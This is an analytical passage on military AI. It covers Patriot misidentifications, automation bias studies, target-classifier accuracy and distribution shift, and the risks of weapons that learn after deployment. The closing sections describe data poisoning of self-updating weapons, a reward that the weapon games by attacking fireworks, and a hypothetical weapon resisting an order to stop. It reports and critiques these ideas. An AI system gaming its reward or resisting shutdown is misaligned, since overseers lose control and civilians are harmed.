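The most authoritative public account is a short summary by the Defense Science Board (2005) of a classified report. Patriot's software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The batteries' job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so an aircraft mislabeled as one meant to the crew that they were under attack.

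The crews had few ways to check the label. Friendly aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which automatically answers a coded radio query, but it performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed the problem many times, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A battery also could not rely on information from radar aircraft or navy ships, because the links between the systems were inadequate. Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

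The summary does not give the number of seconds that either crew had. In 2002 guidance that Kahn and colleagues quote, the US Army warned that the time for a decision was "very limited" once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. The guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, in which Patriot fires by itself at threats that meet set criteria unless a person halts it. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks the threats, but a person has to order the launch.

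Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. They blame the failure of this human check on guidance that favoured automatic operation, training that relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. They quote one researcher's view that the operators were only "nominally in control".

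Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but it cannot be the full one. The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. As far as the public record shows, a crew with no working identification equipment, a weak link to headquarters and a target labelled as an incoming missile did not ignore contrary evidence, and may have had hardly any. Training such a crew to be sceptical would not have enabled them to tell which labels were wrong.

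The board also found that Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war. Its procedures were largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its "missile" labels would be wrong. Crews could therefore have good reason to trust the software during a barrage but not on a quiet day with many friendly aircraft overhead.

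In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. The battery did not fire, so a supervisor watching only for wrong launches would have had no launch to stop.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification equipment, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and improving the flow of information between air-defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The summary does not establish that the army carried out these recommendations. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since all nine engagements succeeded or probably did.

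### Experiments with volunteers

Accidents show that trained crews can accept a wrong label, but researchers have turned to simulations to study how often this happens. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, a volunteer saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

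The robot's advice was random. It had told the volunteers that it could make mistakes, but not that it was guessing. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

| | 135 students, in person | 423 volunteers, online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
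| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference in the online experiment. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. The result is therefore more relevant to weapons, whose operators usually look at labels on a screen.

It is less clear whether the volunteers were irrational. They never learned which answers were right, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believes that should often defer to the robot, but they were mistaken to believe it without evidence. A weapon's supervisor may be in a similar position, because the truth about earlier targets can take days to emerge, if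 it ever does.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked who is most likely to defer. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile in each of ten rounds, with ten seconds for easier rounds and seven for harder ones. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then made a suggestion. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They recorded whether people switched their answers.

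People switched their answers 23% of the time overall. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this pattern reflects overconfidence produced by a little knowledge. People who did well in practice also switched less. Those with a perfect score switched after an AI's suggestion 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

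Because the advice was sometimes right, a 25% switching rate does not by itself show that people switched too often. A more direct measure is how often switching corrected a wrong answer rather than replacing a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, roughly half of the switches that did either were corrections for those who knew least about AI, and nearly 70% were for those who knew most. The 16% figure rests on few people, however, because about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.32 on the index of AI knowledge, where the highest recorded score was 0.86.

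The two studies disagree about how far volunteers can stand in for soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public at this task. That is hard to accept, because their respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Trained operators should do better than that, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. Holbrook and colleagues, by contrast, say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they call for tests with soldiers and police.

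Training could make real operators defer more or less than the volunteers did. If the practice scores are a guide, operators who are good at the task should defer less. But the army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system, and the volunteers had no such training. The experiments also made disagreement easier than it is in service, because volunteers gave their own answer before the researchers asked them to reconsider. A supervisor on the loop usually sees the machine's label first, and nobody asks for a second opinion. Neither study measured how often a person interrupts a weapon unprompted, so the 58% and 67% are not failure rates for real supervisors.

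### One supervisor and many weapons

A supervisor watching several weapons may be looking at another screen when one fails. Suppose one person watches 12 of the launchers in the earlier example, checking each in turn for five seconds. A full round takes a minute, so the supervisor takes 30 seconds on average to reach a failing launcher. That raises t from 18 seconds to 48, which is longer than the 40 seconds the launcher needs to fire all eight missiles.

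An alarm could direct the supervisor to the right screen, but only for faults that the software can detect, and software that has misclassified an aircraft may not detect its error. When a shared fault affects all 12 launchers, stopping them one by one would take too long, so the supervisor needs a single command that stops them all. Using that command because one launcher looks odd would leave the troops undefended, so a careful supervisor will take longer to decide.

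Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They argue that the first phrase assumes people will micromanage robots, which they consider the wrong aim. Under their proposal, modelled on the way many Western armies treat junior officers, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. This realistically describes what one person can do with a dozen weapons. But such command depends on trust, which by their account Australian military doctrine ties to competence at the assigned task. Commanding this way does not shorten t, and the commander still needs other evidence that the weapons deserve the trust.

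### Whether training, design and slower fire restore control

Kahn and colleagues regard automation bias as a tractable problem, and the example suggests where to work on it. Suppose the launcher holds M missiles, the supervisor has probability c of rejecting the first wrong label, and k missiles leave before a stop takes effect. If a supervisor who accepts the first wrong label also accepts the rest, the expected number of wrong attacks is c × k + (1 − c) × M.

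| | A shot every 5 seconds (k = 3) | A shot every 20 seconds (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rejects the label 40% of the time | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Supervisor rejects the label 90% of the time | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The 40% is roughly how often Holbrook's students kept to their own answer. Slower fire and better judgement together reduce the expected number of wrong attacks from 6.0 to 0.8. Slower fire alone reduces it only to 4.8, because a supervisor who believes the label will not use the extra time. Better judgement alone reduces it only to 3.5, because the first three missiles leave too soon.

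Training is meant to raise c. As evidence that it can, Kahn and colleagues compare the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system with much the same automatic modes. The navy prefers human decisions and has several qualified sailors help identify a contact. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

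The Vincennes crew overrode a machine that was right, which is the opposite of automation bias. Researchers call this tendency algorithm aversion, and a speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) lists it beside automation bias among the dangers of military AI. But stress may explain the crew's decision better than distrust does. The evidence that the navy taught its crews scepticism is also weaker than it looks. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. It warns that identification equipment may be faulty, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew following that rule would still shoot despite doubting the equipment.

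Interface design has a mixed record too. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that gave them more prominent alerts. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the update had worked. The pilots of Flight 447 already had too many alerts. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think for themselves before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the participants were planning healthy meals. Thinking first also takes time, which the supervisor of a fast weapon may not have. Giving the supervisor a second source of information, such as a camera or a flight plan, is more promising.

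Slower fire is the surest way to give human supervisors more time, but a weapon that defends against incoming missiles often cannot wait. Crews could instead change modes with the situation, using automatic fire during a barrage and requiring human approval the rest of the time. Switching modes would have suited the 2003 war in Iraq, but the Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, when crews would need the speed of automatic fire just as the risk to friendly aircraft was greatest.

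An operator on the loop is an effective safeguard only if the weapon leaves more time before each attack than crews need in practice to stop it, and if crews can tell, independently of the weapon, when it has mislabelled a target. Armed forces could test both conditions by inserting false targets without warning into long, dull exercises, with crews watching as many weapons as they would in war. They would record how often crews stop the weapon and how quickly. If crews usually stop it too late or don't try, their supervision is nominal, and whoever switches the weapon to automatic is in effect authorising the attacks.

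## Target recognition trained before deployment

A supervisor who cannot independently check a weapon's labels depends on the software that produces them. In newer weapons, this software may include a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort images into categories. Developers train the classifier before the weapon enters service, and it stays the same until they install a new version, so the weapon uses the same software in the field that testers examined. Its error rate can still change, because objects and surroundings in the field may differ from those in the tests.

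### From labelled images to an attack

Developers start with a large collection of images in which people have labelled the objects, for example as tanks, lorries or buses. The classifier is usually a neural network, a series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, which calculates a score for each category from an image. A training program compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the correct category's score. After many passes through the collection, the network gives the correct category the highest score for most of these images.

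Developers hold back some of their images to test whether a classifier works on images it wasn't trained on. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting the collection at random. A random split can make a classifier look better than it is. If a camera photographed one tank several times from almost the same position, near-copies of the training images end up in the test, and a network that has merely memorised the training images will pass.

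The labels can be wrong too. In a talk on the causes of AI failures, Johnson (2022) lists mislabelled data and data that leaves out unusual situations. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, had both problems. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that military volunteers labelled the first images inconsistently and some got fed up and scrawled expletives on them. One US agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A network trained on wrong labels will repeat the errors, and a test that uses labels from the same source will count them as correct.

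In use, the classifier might give an object a score of 0.83 for "tank". Somebody has to decide in advance how high the score must be before the weapon treats the object as a target. Lowering this threshold helps the weapon detect tanks that are half hidden by trees, but also makes it mistake more lorries for tanks.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that an object with a score of s really does have probability s of being a valid target. Let W be the harm from attacking a false target and L the loss from letting a valid one go. Attacking then costs (1 − s) × W on average, and holding fire costs s × L, so attacking is better only if

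s > W / (W + L)

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should attack only when its estimated probability that the target is valid is above 0.9. A gun that defends a ship against missiles needs a much lower threshold, because a single miss could sink the ship. This calculation leaves out the law, which forbids some attacks whatever their military value. It also fails when the recognition system's scores do not match real frequencies, which is often the case.

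### Why most detections can be wrong

Suppose a loitering munition has 10 valid targets and 1,000 false ones (lorries, buses and tractors) in view. Its classifier detects 90% of the valid targets and mistakes 2% of the false ones for valid targets. It therefore makes 9 correct detections and 20 wrong ones. If the munition attacked one of these at random, it would have a 69% chance of attacking a false target.

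The table shows the same scene with two other thresholds. The error rates in the first and last rows are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Valid targets detected | False targets misclassified | Correct detections | Wrong detections | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 6% | 9.8 | 60 | 86% |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 6 | 2 | 25% |

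Even at the high threshold, where the classifier misses four of the ten valid targets, a quarter of its detections are wrong. Yet in a test with 1,000 valid and 1,000 false targets, the classifier at the medium threshold would make 900 correct detections and 20 wrong ones, so only about 2% of its detections would be wrong. A developer could truthfully report that figure, but an army could learn almost nothing from it about how the weapon would perform among ordinary traffic.

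The mix of objects a weapon encounters also changes what a score means. If half of the training images showed valid targets, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of nine to one that the object is valid. Where false targets outnumber valid ones by 100 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 100, or about an 8% chance. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the mix, but in a war they will usually have to guess it.

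Base rates may help reconcile two accounts of how accurate Maven's early models were. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that, a week after combat trials began, the software could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says that more than half of the software's early detections were wrong. Both can be true if the 80% is the share of real objects that the software recognised, and those objects were rare enough for false detections to outnumber correct ones. But neither account defines its figure, and the software may have done worse in some places than in others.

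### High scores for wrong answers

Raising the threshold removes wrong detections only if they score lower than correct ones. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which wrong detections apparently did not score lower. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

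The other well-known number from this test, 90%, was the program's own estimate of how often it was right, not its accuracy before the change. If most of its confidence scores were around 0.9, a weapon with a confidence threshold slightly below that would have attacked nearly everything the program identified, and three-quarters of those identifications were wrong. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. He did not give the number of images or the accuracy under the original conditions, so the test clearly shows overconfidence but is a poor measure of how common it is.

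### When the field differs from the training data

Simpson's program was subject to a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Snow can hide a vehicle's outline, a steep viewing angle hides its sides, and damage changes its shape. Colijn and Podar add that armies may change their uniforms during a long war. A person who knows tanks from photographs can often recognise one in the snow, but a network may rely on features that the snow has covered.

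Several of these shifts affected Maven. Its early models were trained mostly on desert footage. When the military used them in the Philippines, with different objects and a green background, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, according to Manson. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks, or much of anything in the snow, and could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had its vendors retrain the models, and the scores began to recover. But retraining took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war. An autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish an intact tank from a wreck may also attack the wreck again while people are helping the crew.

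The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, describes a comparison from around 2024 in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the 84% to analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. Neither account gives the number of false detections by the soldiers or the software, or the soldiers' accuracy in snow, so the figures don't show that snow affected the software more than the soldiers. Manson says the Maven team itself struggled to compare the two, partly because it had no baseline for people. Its members also argued that the comparison was unfair because the software could search far more territory than any person and leave the checking to people.

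Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured such a shift under controlled conditions using synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radio echoes and works at night and in any weather. He trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple landscapes, then tested it on images from a factory site, a town and a wood. He repeated the experiment with the vehicle blanked out of every image, and again with everything blanked out except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings.

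| Visible part of the image | Correct in the training landscapes | Correct in new landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the familiar landscapes, the network could name the vehicle from the background alone three times out of four, compared with 2.5% of the time by guessing, presumably because certain types tended to stand on certain patches of ground. In the new landscapes the background was misleading, and removing it raised accuracy by 8 points. Accuracy had fallen by 74 points between the familiar and new landscapes, so most of the fall must have other causes. The fall may also be overstated, because the test images from the familiar landscapes may include near-copies of training images, which would inflate accuracy there.

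Engineers have long told a story about a tank classifier that learned to recognise the surroundings instead of the tanks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 29* calls it potentially apocryphal, but Shaya documents a similar problem with radar images. For more than 25 years, radar researchers' main test has been MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99% on it. When Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide, his network still scored 73%. Other researchers had warned about this weakness in 2004 and 2005.

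Viewing angle also affected accuracy. Shaya trained networks on images taken from certain angles above the horizon, then tested them at those angles and others. At familiar angles they were right at least 70% of the time, and usually more. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. He used only 230 images of each vehicle type, so a well-funded military programme should do better overall, though its accuracy may still fall as the angle changes.

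Shaya's last experiment tested the effect of gaps in the training images. Thirty vehicle types had training images from the test angle, and ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network named those ten correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had images from the test angle. It labelled 90% of their images as one of the other thirty types, apparently because it had learned that a vehicle at that angle must be one of them. A weapon could make the same kind of error if its developers had many aerial images of tanks but few of farm machinery. Shaya describes these errors as confident, but his figures don't show how high the top-scoring type scored. A well-chosen minimum score for identification might have prevented some of them.

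Developers can also make a weapon less reliable elsewhere by testing it too often in one place. A model overfits when it learns details of its data that do not hold elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that is trained on images from many climates but field-tested only in temperate Europe. After each trial, engineers adjust it to do better in the next. It may then get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them, and nobody will notice until it is used there.

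### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The highest recent scores come from tests that closely resemble the training data. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports 98% accuracy on MSTAR for the best of several saved versions of a model, and an average of about 96%. It warns that the best version may not do as well on new data, because choosing the version with the highest score partly selects for luck. Since Shaya's network scored 73% on MSTAR without the vehicles, even a 98% score that wasn't inflated by this selection would be weak evidence that a model recognises vehicles.

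Armed forces have few pictures of an enemy's equipment, so some researchers train models on simulated ones. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), models trained on images from one simulator reached 81% accuracy, and models trained on images from another reached 86%. Combining the two simulators improved on the better result by 1.6%, but the resulting models still labelled about a fifth of the images of the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, as the older T-62. That error would rarely matter in a weapon meant to attack any tank. But Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so even identifying the type perfectly would not show which side a tank belonged to.

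*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) examined how well publicly available software works on military images. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, took eight families of detectors trained on civilian pictures and tested them on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway, some of them snowy. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without distinguishing a tank from a car. The best one reached an average precision of 29%.

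Average precision combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed outlines over the whole range of thresholds, so 29% doesn't mean that the detector found 29% of the objects. Some of the errors were trivial, such as an outline that left out a tank's gun barrel. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best score on aerial images from 19% to 27%, but made the detectors worse on images taken from the ground. No detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their result is a reason for caution about putting free software on an armed drone, but it is weak evidence about the best military systems, which do train on such images.

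There is less public evidence about those systems. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson says that the US began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and that a model trained on them has recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the most senior US general. She adds that the accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt the tracking.

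As of 2026, published accuracy ranges from 99% to less than 25%, and differences between networks explain little of that range. Another network that Shaya tested, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the first on MSTAR but was only 17% accurate in the new landscapes. A single accuracy figure for a weapon's classifier is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of where and how the developers tested it.

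### Deliberate deception

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage makes a classifier miss valid targets, and decoys make it detect false ones. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar research, lists deliberate interference, ordinary noise and changes in a target's pose among the conditions that a recognition system must withstand.

Classifiers respond to appearance. C4ISRNET reports that in a US exercise in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank at an army base, then passed the data to a missile unit. They had set out the inflatable as the target, so the algorithm worked as intended. In a war, the same detection would waste a missile and might endanger people living near the decoy. A good decoy can fool soldiers too, but they can then warn others. A fixed model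 does not change after a mistake, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on every copy until the developers find out and retrain it.

Deception harms bystanders most when it makes military and civilian objects look alike. If an army disguises its vehicles as farm lorries, the enemy's developers may lower the classifier's threshold for identifying a target or retrain it to classify lorries as targets. Either change puts real farm lorries in more danger.

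### Recognising an object and judging an attack

Even if a classifier recognised every vehicle perfectly, a weapon that attacked whatever it recognised could still attack unlawfully. A military lorry may be carrying wounded soldiers, whom the laws of war protect, or its crew may be trying to surrender. Developers can train a classifier to detect visible signs such as a white flag or a red cross. But if the wounded are under a canvas cover, the lorry looks the same as one full of ammunition, and better image recognition cannot help. A soldier could not tell from the picture either, but might have heard on the radio that an evacuation was under way.

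An attack is also unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A classifier might count the people near a target, but the advantage depends on the commander's plans, which are not in the image. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies published up to 2023, Cools and Maathuis (2024) report that no practical method exists for reproducing this judgement in software. They also conclude that AI is worse than people at recognising objects in complex surroundings.

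A strike in February 2026 shows how an attack can go wrong without any error in image recognition. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed over 170 people, mostly students. It adds that American officials told the New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, ageing databases contributed to the strike, and the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. A database failure could also have misled people working without AI, though critics of the war blame targeting errors on overreliance on AI. Some targeting experts have responded by calling for more automation, such as software that checks each target against public maps and refers any conflict to a person.

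### What armed forces and developers said in 2026

Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, in a post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He and other American commanders did not publicly claim that year that image classifiers were ready to select targets alone. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how Maven marks possible targets with yellow boxes and analysts validate the labels. CSIS says the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

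That pace makes it hard to know how much the validation achieves. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system can now process 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds, and that the ability to cross-check them is quietly declining. Many people share the work, so each has longer than 17 seconds. But Kraus recounts that an officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If officers approve nearly everything, the number of strikes measures the system's speed but not how often it is right.

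Some people in the military and the arms industry expect to hand more over to machines. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, told Manson that all of this would ultimately become automated, but he gave no error rate with this prediction. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapon maker, Matviyuk, whose narrower claim fits the measurements better. He considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

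Supporters can also point to an American raid in Maven's early days when, Kraus writes, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Nobody can test the first claim, and the second is too strong, given that soldiers recognised more tanks than Maven did. The raid is good evidence for using a classifier to assist a person, who can check what it finds and ignore its false alarms, but an autonomous weapon would attack whatever it misidentified as a target.

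In 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon wanted to permit "any lawful use" and responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Claude is a language model that helps analysts query and summarise data, so the dispute has little bearing on the accuracy of the image classifiers that find tanks. Liezenga and colleagues, whose work is more relevant to that question, say that a human operator would have to assess the threat from anything their detectors found, and that they did not intend the models for operational use.

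The evidence is strongest for weapons that search for distinctive, uncamouflaged equipment in places that closely match their training data, with few similar civilian objects nearby. Outside those conditions, the weapon needs a way to detect when its identifications are unreliable, and its own scores may not show this. Shaya suggests using the viewing angle, which is always available to the system. If the nearest training images of a vehicle were taken from a very different angle, the software should refer the decision to an analyst. An autonomous weapon with no analyst would have to hold fire, and its developers would have to accept in advance that it will sometimes fail to attack real targets.

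## Learning after deployment

A classifier that never changes after deployment will repeat its mistakes until developers replace it. A weapon that learns after deployment updates its model with data gathered in service, which could correct some of those mistakes but would also make the earlier test results out of date.

### Fixed, retrained and self-updating models

A fixed model keeps the same parameters, the numbers set during training, for as long as the weapon uses it. Its outputs still vary with its inputs. A drone that maps the ground as it flies is not learning in the sense used here, because its model's parameters stay the same.

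When developers retrain a model between missions, they use data collected in the field to produce a new version, which they can test before anyone loads it onto a weapon. A self-updating model changes during the mission, so the weapon's next attack uses a version that no one has tested.

Most AI systems are fixed, according to Ayeza Areej's September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. There is also good evidence that models are retrained between missions, at least in software that finds targets for people. Maven's vendors, for example, retrained its models on new images of Russian tanks. But there appears to be no confirmed public case of a weapon updating its own targeting model during a mission.

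Areej says that two incidents in 2026 were not cases of military AI adapting to battlefield data, though they might look like it. In June a report claimed that ten Ukrainian drones had identified and attacked targets by themselves after losing their communications link. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It had an onboard chip and apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. A fixed model could have selected the targets in both incidents. But armed forces keep such software secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no weapon learns from battlefield data.

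### How an update can go wrong

Learning works as a loop. The weapon gathers new data and receives some signal of whether its output was right. It then changes its parameters and behaves differently, which affects the data it gathers next. A common rule for changing a parameter is

new value = old value − η × slope

The slope is how quickly the error grows as the parameter increases, so the rule moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. A high rate helps the model keep up with changing conditions, but also lets a few bad examples change it a great deal.

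Feedback on whether the system was right is often the weakest part of the learning loop. During training, people supply the correct labels, but in the field there may be nobody to do so. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) describe a framework they built with the aim of tracking activity on the decks of US Navy ships. Live images have no labels, so the framework cannot measure its accuracy on them. It relies on substitutes, such as the gap between its two highest scores, and adds images to its training data when it has labelled them confidently.

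This can make the model worse if the confident labels are wrong. The loitering munition in the previous section made 9 correct detections and 20 wrong ones. If it used all 29 as new examples of tanks, 69% of the examples would actually show lorries, buses or tractors, and the updated model would probably mistake more lorries for tanks. Observing the result of each attack might not correct the labels, because a burning lorry looks much like a burning tank.

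An update can also damage what the model already does well. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so changing them for a new task can ruin its performance on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After three months of learning in snow, a weapon might be worse at distinguishing tanks from farm machinery in spring. Goodman and colleagues' framework checks for forgetting with a stored set of test images, but this can detect only the loss of skills those images test.

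An enemy can exploit this learning by planting misleading data, a tactic known as data poisoning. A fixed model is fooled by a decoy only while the decoy is in view, but if a weapon learns from the decoy, the error stays in its parameters after the enemy removes it. The weapon might learn to ignore a type of military vehicle, or to attack a type of civilian one. Retraining between missions has the same weakness, but gives engineers time to inspect the data first.

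Finally, copies of one weapon can become different as they learn. If ten identical drones learn separately in ten districts, they will soon have ten different models. They are then less likely to all fail together, which was the worst case for identical weapons, but a test of one drone would reveal little about the other nine. Sharing every update would keep the drones identical, but it would also spread any bad update to all ten.

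### Badly specified rewards

Some systems use reinforcement learning, changing their behaviour by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. Hua (2020) points out in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that this method merges training and use, which are separate stages for traditional networks. The designers have to choose a reward that the machine can measure, and that reward may differ from what they want.

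Colijn and Podar imagine a system whose task is to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the sound of gunfire. It starts attacking building sites and celebratory fireworks, because silencing them also reduces the noise. In another scenario, a self-adapting weapon learns to attack bridges and power plants because it calculates that the enemy depends on them.

A penalty for harming civilians is the obvious remedy, but it affects learning only if the weapon finds out about the harm. Suppose that the weapon gains 1 point for silencing any source of noise, and loses W points if it then discovers that the source was civilian. If the probability of discovery is d, the average reward for attacking a civilian source is

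1 − d × W

If W is 9 and the weapon discovers one in ten of its mistakes, the average reward is still positive, at 0.1, so learning will make such attacks more common. The designers could raise W to 100, which would lower the average to −9. But they would have to know d to choose a suitable penalty, and d could fall during the mission, for example when smoke blocks the cameras.

Developers can also train a fixed model with a bad reward, but testers then have a chance to notice the resulting behaviour before deployment. A weapon that continues to learn may find a loophole in its reward after deployment. Colijn and Podar rely on thought experiments, which cannot show how often this would happen or support their broad conclusion that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons. They also warn that a weapon might resist an order to stop, but it would need some means of blocking the order.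 Blanchard and colleagues note that a system's hardware and software limit what it can do, however unpredictable it is. A cut-off switch that the learning software cannot affect would still work.

### Unpredictable and unexplainable behaviour

Blanchard and colleagues, citing earlier work by Taddeo and others, define the predictability problem as people's limited certainty about how an autonomous weapon will behave in use. They treat predictability as a spectrum and do not expect either extreme in practice.

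Hua explains why learning would make a weapon less predictable. Someone who knows a weapon's "if X, then Y" rule can work out how it will respond to X. If the weapon learns, they also need to know what it has encountered since launch, because its experience may have changed the rule.

Hua distinguishes unpredictable behaviour, which is hard to anticipate, from inscrutable behaviour, which is hard to explain afterwards. A weapon can have one problem without the other. A landmine's mechanism is easy to explain, but nobody can predict who will step on it. Testers may know from thousands of trials that a fixed neural network is right 98% of the time in certain conditions, yet be unable to explain why it classified a particular lorry as a tank. Learning in service makes both problems worse, because the trials go out of date and investigators have to recover the exact version of the model that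 made a mistake before they can try to explain it.

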